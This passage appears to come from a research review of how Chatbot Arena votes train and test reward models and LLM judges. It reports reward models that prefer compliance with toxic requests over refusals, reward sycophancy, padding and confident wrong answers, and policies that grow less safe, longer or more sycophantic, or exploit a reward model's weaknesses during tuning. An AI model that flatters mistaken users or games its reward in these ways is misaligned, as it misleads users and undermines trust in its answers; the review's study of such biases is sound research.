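Movva and colleagues kept the prompts and answers the same and changed only which answer was chosen. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B on the 2024 and 2025 arena votes, then tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2. It picked the right answer 8.9% of the time. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so the model had learned to prefer the wrong answers.

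They then took the pairs that most strongly showed the anti-refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. In most of these pairs, visitors had voted against a refusal of a toxic request. The retrained reward model's safety score rose as more pairs were reversed, reaching 46.2% with all 1,000 reversed. Its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, changed by less than the margin of error.

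Movva and colleagues trained on only part of the roughly 240,000 votes in the two releases, but the reversed votes were probably still no more than a few percent of the training data. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, reversed labels at random, and accuracy on the original RewardBench changed little until they had reversed 30–40% of the labels.

Targeted reversals have such a large effect because they all fall on the same kind of pair. Suppose a dataset has 1,500 pairs in which one model refuses a plainly harmful request, and the refusal wins 10% of the votes. The table compares the effect of reversing a random 30% of all votes in the dataset with that of reversing 1,000 of these 1,500.

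| Votes used for training | Refusal wins | Score gap in favour of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| As cast | 10% | −2.20 |
| Random 30% of all votes reversed | 34% | −0.66 |
| 1,000 of the 1,500 reversed | 63% | +0.55 |

Only the targeted reversals make the reward model favor refusals instead of penalizing them. The model learns everything else from the same votes as before.

This is strong evidence that the visitors' choices caused the poor safety score. Both versions used the same model, prompts, answers and training method, so none of these can explain the 37-point difference. The experiment also answers the main objection to the comparison of 14 datasets. Toxic prompts alone did not make the reward model unsafe, since it became much safer with the same prompts and different choices on a small number of pairs.

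The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, perhaps because many milder votes against refusals remained. Movva and colleagues do not report a separate test of whether it had begun to reward refusals of harmless requests.

They also did not tune a policy with the reward model. A low safety score for a reward model does not always carry over to the policy. Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback reward model scored 52.2% on the safety pairs of the original RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, yet the policy they tuned with it kept a safety score of 91.8. That reward model's score was close to chance, however. One that scores 8.9% where guessing gives 25% tends to rank unsafe answers above safe ones and is more likely to make the policy less safe, as the PPO result with the 2023 votes suggests.

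### Whose judgement replaces the visitor's

Reversing a vote means deciding that the visitor was wrong, and nothing in the votes supports that decision. Movva and colleagues made it by reading examples and judging that the refusals were correct. RewardBench 2 also reflects its makers' view of what a safe answer is, so the rise to 46.2% shows closer agreement with that view.

Few people would object to reversing most of the published examples. But the pairs were selected by the strength of the feature, not by judging each case separately. One example is the interview with the plane crash survivor, where the refusal was arguably excessive. If that pair was among the 1,000, its reversal trained the reward model to favour such refusals.

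Deleting the disputed votes, which may seem more modest than reversing them, works only if it removes nearly all the votes of that kind, and the reward model then has to get its standard for refusals from other data. In the example above, deleting 1,000 of the 1,500 pairs would leave 500 in which refusals still win only 10% of the time, so the score gap would stay at −2.20.

The choice of standard also affects which models look best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the arena ranking with the same 1,000 votes reversed, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Developers could use the same technique to reverse any preference they dislike, including one that most users would defend.

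### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Ivison and colleagues' comparison using arena votes and a newer chat model. The reward-model experiment partly fills this gap, since it used votes from 2024 and 2025 and a newer base model. It shows that voters still disliked refusals in those years, but it does not show how a current model would behave after tuning on their votes.

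The closest successor is *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compares five DPO datasets on newer models. The datasets it discusses, such as UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, are not arena votes. Its results still give reason for caution about the 2024 comparison, because the ranking of datasets partly depended on the base model. For example, UltraFeedback overtook a dataset called ORPO on instruction following and reasoning when the researchers tuned a Qwen model.

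*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on data with 0%, 30% or 70% arena conversations. The three resulting models won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on arena prompts, with GPT-4o as judge. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Because this was supervised fine-tuning and not preference tuning, the gain shows that arena data helps a model do well on arena prompts, but not whether voters' preferences passed into the model.

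NVIDIA's vote-trained judges don't provide a controlled comparison either. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the judge's accuracy on two public benchmarks and an internal test rose steadily during training, but this doesn't show how much the votes contributed. The training mix also included synthetic safety data, which may offset the voters' dislike of refusals, whether or not NVIDIA added it for that reason.

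### Length, formatting and flattery

So far, visitors' dislike of refusals is the only arena preference that researchers have traced from the votes to a tuned model. They found that models became less safe after DPO on each of two releases and after PPO with a reward model. The experiment with reversed votes linked the same kind of safety loss in a reward model to particular visitor votes.

No published experiment seems to have tuned a model on arena votes and then checked for voters' other preferences by measuring the length, formatting or confidence of its answers, or how often it agrees with mistaken users. Ivison and colleagues used 11 benchmarks, none of which counts words or headings or tests for flattery. Shen and colleagues dropped every example longer than 512 tokens before training, so their reward models are unlikely to have shown the full effect of a preference for longer answers.

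The nearest substitute is an experiment by Ferrara and colleagues that used paid annotators' judgements. DPO on those judgements made a small model's answers a third longer but barely changed how often it used Markdown. In the available comparisons, arena voters favour length less than paid annotators do, so training on their votes could lengthen answers less.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that its length corrections curbed "rapid growth" in the number of tokens the model used. That growth is not evidence of arena voters' influence, because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning can lengthen that reasoning for many reasons.

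A first test would need no new training. The Allen Institute for AI has published the version of TÜLU 2 tuned with PPO on the 2023 votes. Researchers could give it and the starting model the same questions and count the words, headings and bullet points in their answers. They could then present both models with false claims to see which agrees more often. Running the same test on a version tuned on UltraFeedback would show whether any change was specific to arena votes or a common result of preference tuning. The votes are all from spring 2023, so the test could miss preferences that visitors developed as chatbots changed.

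## Bias tests on finished reward models and judges

Researchers can test a finished reward model for biases even if its developer never published the training data. They change one feature of an answer, keep the content the same and check whether the score changes. These tests have shown that public reward models respond to length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user. Most of the models tested have no documented link to arena votes, so the votes cannot be the only source of these biases.

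### Changing one feature at a time

In the earlier example about red wine in a carpet, one answer explains in a sentence how to blot the stain and dab it with cold water, and another gives the same steps as a numbered list. If a reward model scores the sentence at 1.2 and the list at 1.7, the list format adds 0.5 to the score on this question. Researchers repeat the comparison on many questions and count how often the list scores higher. This is called a counterfactual test because it estimates what the score would have been if only the format had been different.

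Changing only one feature of an answer is hard because researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite it, and the model may also tidy the wording. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice. For example, GPT-4o turns the original into a list, then turns the list back into plain text. The test compares the two rewritten versions and leaves out the original, so both carry traces of GPT-4o's editing.

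These tests can make a mild preference look extreme. Suppose voters pick the list version of an answer 55% of the time when the content is equal. A reward model that fits those votes perfectly scores lists 0.2 higher, so it ranks the list first in every such pair. The jump from 55% to 100% comes from turning a score into a choice, not from a training failure. It matters in practice because developers often keep only the highest-scoring answer.

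### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, with 100 questions for each: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from the arena, but the votes came from three people who judged each pair, with the majority deciding. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork set of about 77,000 pairs.

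On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the pattern varied by feature:

- **Length.** The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, people 33.7%.
- **Jargon.** The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, people 20.9%. The models did not favour jargon so much as fail to share people's dislike of it.
- **Structure.** The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often.
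- **Vagueness.** The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did.
- **Sycophancy.** People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often.

Longer answers tend to win in ordinary preference data, but the arena votes could not settle whether people like the length itself or the extra content that usually comes with it. When GPT-4o lengthened an answer and tried to change nothing else, paid annotators chose the longer version only a third of the time. This suggests that much of the apparent preference for length is a preference for the extra content. The preference for structure looks more genuine, since it remained when the content stayed the same. Arena visitors may differ from these annotators.

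People's verdicts on single pairs were also unreliable. The paper's agreement measure counts a unanimous verdict as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as 67%, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The annotators averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. A reward model could hardly have matched such verdicts pair by pair, so its overall preference for longer answers is better evidence of bias than how often it disagreed with the annotators. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves and knew what they were testing for.

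### What the training data contributed

To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one answer was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these shares correspond to score gaps of 0.64 and 0.18, which would decide any pair with equal content.

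The paper describes these as human choices, but ArmoRM labelled most of the Skywork set. The imbalance may therefore reflect ArmoRM's preferences more than people's. Its link to the models' biases is also only a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain the models from scratch on balanced data.

The researchers tried to correct the finished models with new data. For each feature, they took 500 to 1,000 pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs taught the reward models to associate the feature with worse answers. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 examples from the arena. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

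| Feature | How often the models chose it | How often they disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

After the correction, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. But the correction clearly brought them closer to people only on vagueness and jargon. After the length correction, the models chose the longer answer about 45% of the time, closer to people's 34%, but they disagreed with people on almost as many pairs as before. The models had already matched people's preferences on structure, so the correction moved them away from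 those preferences.

### Padding, hedging and agreement in newer models

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models: an older one based on DeBERTa, one from the Allen Institute for AI and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. For the length test, a language model wrote three solutions to each of a set of school maths problems: a wrong one, a correct one of about the same length (170 to 180 words) and a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). An unbiased reward model should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

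The researchers ran two more tests on four sets of questions. In one, the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In the other, the user's message suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers counted how often the reward model then scored that answer higher. They included only questions on which the model had scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion.

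| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one | Same, with padding | Points lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |

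The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time when that was also much longer. The four newer models had the opposite problem, and padding lowered their accuracy by 7 to 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the curated training data, which the developers had designed to remove the preference for verbosity. On RewardBench 2, however, the newer models' scores still rose with length, perhaps partly because the better answers there are longer.

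All five models penalised hedging. In most tests they also scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, although hedging does less harm when the answer is wrong. The Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged version higher on fewer than 1% of the maths questions. On one set of factual questions, however, the Allen Institute model favoured the hedged version 63% of the time.

This penalty resembles arena voters' dislike of answers that admit uncertainty. But even a slight bias against hedging is enough for a reward model to rank the confident answer first in nearly every pair with equal content, so the severity of the penalty is weak evidence of where it came from. The public data used to build Skywork-Reward-V2 may include arena votes, but nobody has shown that it does.

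Some of these biases were easy to remove. For length, Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations on padded and on concise solutions and took the difference as a "length direction". They then subtracted the component along that direction from every activation. With padded solutions, the Allen Institute model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the DeBERTa model's artificial advantage disappeared. A similar correction shrank the hedging penalty to less than four points in every model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

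The method did not reduce the bias towards agreeing with the user. After the correction, the Allen Institute model agreed with mistaken users on maths questions 89% of the time, up from 76%. On questions it had got wrong by itself, it followed a correct suggestion from the user only 28% of the time, down from 96%. Users' suggestions are often useful evidence, and the model's legitimate use of them seems to overlap internally with sycophancy.

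A bias can have a smaller effect in practice than in these tests. When the five models each picked the best of 64 ordinary solutions to a maths problem, the length correction raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Ordinary solutions to the same problem presumably differ much less in length than the artificial pairs do.

### When voters chose the plainer answer

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses arena votes to test reward models. Its test set, Arena-StyleConflict, contains 1,000 pairs of answers from English, single-turn conversations without code in the July 2025 release. In each pair, the voter chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown formatting. Nobody rewrote the answers, so their content differs too, and this is not a counterfactual test.

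The table shows how often five reward models agreed with the voter, before and after a correction that the paper proposes.

| Reward model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 50.7% | 69.6% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1% | 45.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| Average | 32.8% | 50.8% |

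Scores below 50% do not prove that a reward model misrepresents voters, because the test contains only votes that went against voters' usual preference. A scorer that always picks the longer answer would get every pair in the test wrong, but it would beat guessing on arena votes as a whole if voters usually prefer longer answers. Careless votes are also somewhat overrepresented in the test, because an accidental click is more likely than a considered vote to go against the trend.

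The results still suggest that some reward models exaggerate the voters' preference for longer answers. RM-Mistral-7B picked the longer answer in about 80% of the pairs where the voter had rejected it. It presumably did so at least as often where the voter had preferred the longer answer, so its overall rate should be 80% or higher. In the earlier analysis of arena votes by Findeis and colleagues, the more verbose answer won 58% of votes and the more formatted one 62%. Voters may choose an answer more often than that when it is both much longer and no less formatted, but probably not 80% of the time. The Skywork model, at 77%, also appears to exaggerate the preference. The two GRM models, at 64% and 66%, are too close to the voters' likely rate to tell whether they exaggerate it.

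Voters who prefer long answers on average still choose a short one when it suits the question. A reward model can learn this only if it can distinguish those questions from others. Otherwise it gives longer answers the same average bonus on every question, and a shorter answer scores higher only if its other qualities outweigh that bonus.

InternLM2-7B-Reward, the only one of the five models known to have been trained on arena votes, had the weakest bias towards longer answers. Training on votes from 2023 may have helped it score short answers higher when visitors prefer them, but the votes were at most 1.4% of its data. It still had a stylistic bias, choosing the correct answer only 19% of the time on the hardest chat questions in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style.

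The correction changes only a reward model's final layer. The researchers first use the Skywork pairs to find how the model represents seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. The method then estimates which features most affect the scores of a new set of answers and reduces their weight, without using any votes on those answers. Arena-StyleConflict can't show whether the corrected models are unbiased, because a model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. However, the researchers limited how much each change could reduce accuracy on ordinary Skywork pairs, which makes a complete reversal of the bias unlikely.

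They also tested how the bias affects a policy by using RM-Mistral-7B to tune two small language models. With the original reward model, the average answer from Qwen3-4B grew from 274 to 331 words. With the corrected one, it grew only to 285, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated these answers slightly better (4.53 out of 10, against 4.29). For Llama-3.2-3B, the original reward model lengthened answers from 301 to 318 words and nearly doubled their sycophancy score. The corrected one shortened them to 291 words and halved that score, with no loss in rated quality. The length bias therefore passed from the reward model to both policies. However, there is no known link between RM-Mistral-7B and arena votes.

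### Social bias in a model with some arena votes

InternLM2-7B-Reward also appears in a study of social bias. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and preference-tuned language models on stereotypes, safety and moral judgement, and examined five of them closely. Those five included InternLM2-7B-Reward, whose training data included some votes, and a Llama-based model trained on the curated Skywork set, so the two can be compared.

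The StereoSet test pairs a sentence about a person with three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one unrelated to the context. WinoGender uses sentences about people in various occupations and compares versions that differ only in the pronoun. The table shows the results for both tests as percentages, converted from log-odds.

| The reward model prefers… | InternLM2-7B | Skywork-8B |
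|---|---|---|
| the safe answer to a risky request | 88% | 92% |
| the continuation that contradicts a stereotype | 59% | 49% |
| the same, for race only | 67% | 57% |
| the same, for occupations only | 52% | 42% |
| an irrelevant continuation to a stereotyped one | 56% | 13% |
| "she" to "he" | 60% | 27% |

InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes more often, but it also ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotyped one more than half the time. If developers used it to pick answers, it might reject relevant ones. Skywork-8B favoured the stereotype for gender and occupation and the opposite for race and religion. Its overall 49% looks neutral only because these biases cancel out.

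We can learn almost nothing about arena votes from these differences, because the two reward models started from different language models and InternLM2-7B trained on far more data. The analyses of arena votes also did not report any preference for or against stereotypes that a reward model could have learned. The four-point difference in safety fits the voters' dislike of refusals, but ArmoRM and another of the five models scored lower than InternLM2-7B on the same test.

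The wording of the prompt affected the results more than most of the differences between the two models did. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence, InternLM2-7B's preference for the irrelevant continuation fell from 56% to 13%, and its preference for contradicting stereotypes fell from 59% to 45%. A similar instruction raised Skywork-8B's preference for "she" from 27% to 39%. The original gap between the models was therefore a result of the prompt's wording rather than the training data.

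### Are arena votes the source?

No published bias test seems to compare the same reward model trained with and without arena votes. The available tests therefore show only that these biases also appear in models trained without the votes. All four models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured longer answers more than people did, and the listed labellers of their Skywork training data include no arena visitors.

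Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that annotators are often told to choose the more informative answer, which is usually also the longer one. A reward model can then learn to prefer longer answers even if every annotator follows the instructions.

LLM judges have similar biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their pairs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the more sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Their choices also differed greatly from people's on length and vagueness. Companies that test models on the arena can receive private voting data, so arena votes could have influenced these three judges, but nobody has documented that they did. The 2023 Vicuna judge and NVIDIA's recent judges do have a documented link to the arena, but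 no published test seems to isolate how they respond to length, formatting or flattery.

A reward can also favor sycophancy when no person votes and the written instructions forbid it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. A language model graded a set of answers on the 89 criteria most relevant to the experiments and also ranked the same answers, guided by the constitution. The researchers then fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted grades predicted the rankings.

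The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative with GPT-OSS 20B as grader and judge and close to zero with Qwen3 14B, but it was positive with Gemma 3 12B, which means that Gemma's rankings favoured sycophantic answers once the other criteria were accounted for. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. They then trained the models on the best answers to each prompt, as picked by the new reward. Before the correction, the models rated a poem or a mathematical solution higher if the user claimed to like it. A strong penalty removed most of this difference, and it also worked on written arguments, which the training had not included.

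The positive weight for Gemma could still have a human origin, because Gemma's rankings reflect its earlier training, which may have included human preferences. A preference that began with voters or annotators could therefore reappear in labels that a model produces years later, and neither the labels nor the constitution would show where it came from.

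## Votes as the yardstick: agreement with voters and a live test with users

Researchers use arena votes to test reward models and judges as well as to train them. They usually check whether the scorer prefers the same answer as the visitor who voted. The test works for any reward model or judge, including those trained entirely on curated data. In 2024, a team that included the arena's operators found that this agreement was the best available predictor of which reward models would produce chat models that arena users like. But they tested only nine reward models, and arena users supplied both the benchmark votes and the final judgments of the chat models, so the study can't show whether those users' preferences are good ones to train on.

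### Two ways to test a scorer

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its first part, PPE Preference, has 16,038 arena votes on pairs of answers from 20 popular models. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, and just over half are in English. The researchers chose models that had already been preference-tuned because they expected these to be harder to tell apart. The paper reports 6,120 voters, but it gives the same number for its later live test, where it is consistent with the average number of votes per person.

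A scorer's accuracy is the share of votes in which it prefers the visitor's choice. Ties do not count, so random guessing gives 50%. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool to remove potentially harmful conversations, so few of the remaining requests are ones a model should refuse. A reward model that had learned to favour compliance with toxic requests could therefore do well on PPE.

The second part, PPE Correctness, uses no votes. It has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. A language model answered each prompt 32 times, and a program checked every answer. The researchers dropped most prompts on which nearly all or nearly none of the answers were right. They drew five pairs of answers per prompt, each with one right and one wrong. Both answers in a pair come from the same language model, so a scorer can't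 succeed by recognising a stronger model's style.

Frick and colleagues also tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. It got only 46% of the checkable pairs right but matched 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (59.3%). On votes where the shorter answer had won, however, the rule matched 6%, while Nemotron matched 62.7%, more than any other scorer in the study. InternLM2-7B, trained partly on arena votes, matched 45.8% of these votes, the lowest of the nine reward models in the live test. It had shown the weakest length bias of the five models in the BIASREDUCER study, so that ranking depended partly on which models it was compared with.

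### The live test

Benchmark accuracy is useful to developers only if it predicts what happens after tuning. Frick and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They picked nine popular, general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench.
2. They collected 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from the arena, 500 from a mathematics test and 500 from a test of general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each.
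3. Each reward model scored all the answers. Its favourite became the chosen answer, and an answer from a randomly drawn place in its ranking became the rejected one. The draw was the same for all nine.
4. They tuned nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, each on one reward model's 8,000 pairs. The reward model's choices were the only planned difference between the copies.
5. For six days in September 2024, randomly selected arena visitors compared answers from these copies and three untuned Llama models, without seeing the names. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 per model.

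The table shows each reward model's accuracy on the two parts of PPE and the arena score of the copy tuned with it.

| Reward model | Votes matched | Checkable pairs right | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
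| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (untuned model) | – | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Only the top four reward models clearly improved on the untuned model. The intervals for the other five overlap with the untuned model's. Even the largest lead over the untuned model, 38 points, means winning only about 55% of comparisons. Still, the best copy came within 12 points of the untuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size.

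One of the two InternLM2 reward models finished third and the other finished near the bottom, 31 points behind, so a small share of votes in the training data did not reliably help. Larger size did not reliably help either, since the largest reward model came last.

### What predicted the result

Accuracy on votes predicted the arena scores better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried. Calculated from the table's overall figures, the correlation with the arena score is about 0.71 for accuracy on votes and about 0.60 for accuracy on checkable answers, where 1 would be a perfect straight line and 0 no relationship. The prediction improved to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any area during training.

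RewardBench scores, by contrast, correlated negatively with the arena scores. Frick and colleagues had picked models from the top of that benchmark, so the models' scores were close together and small chance differences could have made the correlation negative. A wider range of models, including some very weak ones, might well have produced a positive correlation. The overlap between RewardBench and the first Skywork training set may also have inflated some scores, and both Skywork models finished slightly below the untuned Llama.

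Nine reward models are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.71 among nine models runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the lead of vote accuracy over checkable answers could easily be due to chance. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which came first and second on both vote accuracy and arena score. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.28. Four of the nine people who wrote the PPE paper had also worked on Athene. The visitors voted blind, so this overlap is no reason to doubt their votes, but Athene's training data are unpublished. If the data include arena votes, that could explain both the models' high accuracy and their success with arena users.

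Using DPO also limits the result. A reward model with an exploitable flaw might do well in this test but badly with PPO, where the policy keeps generating new answers during training. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tuned only one base model.

### Arena prompts, arena votes and arena users

The arena supplied most of the tuning prompts, all the votes in PPE Preference and all the people who judged the results. The 7,000 tuning prompts came from the same sample of 50,000 votes as the benchmark. The arena's operators helped write the paper and announced the benchmark on their own site, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. The live test therefore shows only that reward models which agree with arena users tend to produce language models that arena users like.

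This could be true even if those users had poor taste. Suppose two reward models judge content equally well, but one also favours formatted answers and the other ignores formatting. On pairs with equally good content, where voters choose the formatted answer 60% of the time, the first model matches 60% of the votes and the second 50%. A policy tuned with the first will format more of its answers and win more arena votes. Vote accuracy would correctly predict the more popular policy, although neither policy gives better advice.

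Frick and colleagues checked part of this with style control. After they adjusted for length and Markdown, the best copy's lead over the untuned model fell from 38 points to 32, and the lead of the copy tuned with InternLM2-7B fell from 26 to 24. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than length and Markdown. The link between vote accuracy and arena score weakened slightly, while the link between accuracy on checkable answers and arena score did not change. Style control does not adjust for a confident tone or for agreement with a mistaken user, so these could still account for some of the gain.

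The result is still informative despite this circularity. Visitors judged new answers from newly tuned models, so vote accuracy predicted something not already in the benchmark. That may be enough for a developer whose customers resemble arena visitors. The checkable answers also give some independent support, because no voter labelled them and reward models that did better on them also tended to produce more popular policies. But the live test measured only popularity. Researchers would have to test the nine tuned copies directly to find out whether agreement with voters also leads to more accurate or safer models.

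### Judges checked against votes

Researchers have checked LLM judges against arena votes since the arena's first months. In the 2023 study that produced the Vicuna judge, Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the answer pairs from about 3,000 single-turn votes. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. GPT-4 agreed with the voter 64% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three outcomes. Excluding every case in which either verdict was a tie raised agreement to 87% but left only 1,944 cases.

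Newer judges score far lower on PPE. The best single judge, GPT-4o, matched 67.7% of the votes, and a combination of several judges matched 68.6%. PPE is a harder test, so the lower scores don't mean that judges got worse. It compares only strong models and doesn't let judges skip the pairs on which they are unsure. The 2023 votes included many mismatches, such as GPT-4 against weak open models like Dolly-12B. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the pairs behind it.

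An LLM judge's agreement with voters also depends on its prompt. GPT-4o-mini matched 66.5% of the PPE votes with one standard prompt and 62.8% with another. That gap is almost as large as the one between Athene-RM-70B and InternLM2-7B.

Many developers of judge-based benchmarks check them against the arena's ranking instead of individual votes. In Arena-Hard, for example, a judge compares models' answers to 500 difficult prompts. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that Arena-Hard has 90.8% agreement with the arena ranking and costs about $20 per model tested. Agreement on rankings also depends on the measure: MT-Bench, an older benchmark, had a rank correlation of 89.9% with the arena, but only 22.6% on a stricter measure that accounts for margins of error. *Auto-Arena* (2024) calls arena scores "a trustworthy indicator of human preferences" and reports a rank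 correlation of 91.7% for its own method, based on nine models.

Matching voters' ranking of two models is much easier than matching their individual votes. Suppose voters prefer model A's answer to model B's 60% of the time, and a scorer picks A's answer in a random 52% of comparisons. With enough comparisons, the scorer will rank A above B, as the voters do. Yet it will match only 50.4% of their votes, which is hardly better than guessing.

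In PPE, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest vote accuracy of all the scorers tested, at 56.6%, but its ranking of the 20 models had a 95.5% correlation with the arena's ranking, close to GPT-4o's correlation. In the live test, a scorer's rank correlation had almost no relationship with the arena score of the policy tuned with it. This makes sense because tuning uses verdicts on single pairs, where errors don't average out as they do in a ranking. A judge that reproduces the arena ranking may be fine for comparing models but a poor source of training rewards.

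Agreement with the arena also doesn't show that a judge rewards substance. According to *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judge-based benchmarks produce rankings similar to one another's and to the arena's, but different from those of tests with fixed answers. Judges and voters may agree because they pick up useful qualities that fixed-answer tests miss, or because they share a taste for style.

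LLM judges now often replace users in the final test of a tuned policy, since live tests are slow and expensive. In the RM-NLHF study, for example, Wang and colleagues tuned one policy with their reward model and another with a version trained only on verdicts, then had four judges compare the policies' answers on a newer version of Arena-Hard. The RM-NLHF policy won by 57.7% to 34.4% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, but by only 49.5% to 44.0% with Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It won with all four judges, so the direction of the result looks reliable, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the judge.

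### The highest accuracy a scorer can reach

People disagree about which of two answers is better, so no scorer can match every vote. Suppose 70% of arena visitors would prefer answer A to answer B, but the dataset contains only one visitor's vote on the pair. A scorer that picks A has a 70% chance of matching that vote, and no scorer can do better without knowing who voted. The highest accuracy a scorer can reach on a dataset is the average, over all pairs, of the share of people who would choose the more popular answer.

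If that share is p for every pair, and a scorer finds the more popular answer in a fraction q of pairs, then

measured accuracy = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

With p at 70%, a scorer that always finds the more popular answer gets 70%. One that finds it 90% of the time gets 66%, and one that finds it 80% of the time gets 62%. The last two figures are close to the results for Athene-RM-70B and InternLM2-7B. A gap of four points on PPE could therefore reflect a gap of about ten points in how often the two models find the more popular answer. A score in the sixties doesn't necessarily make either model a bad predictor of majority opinion.

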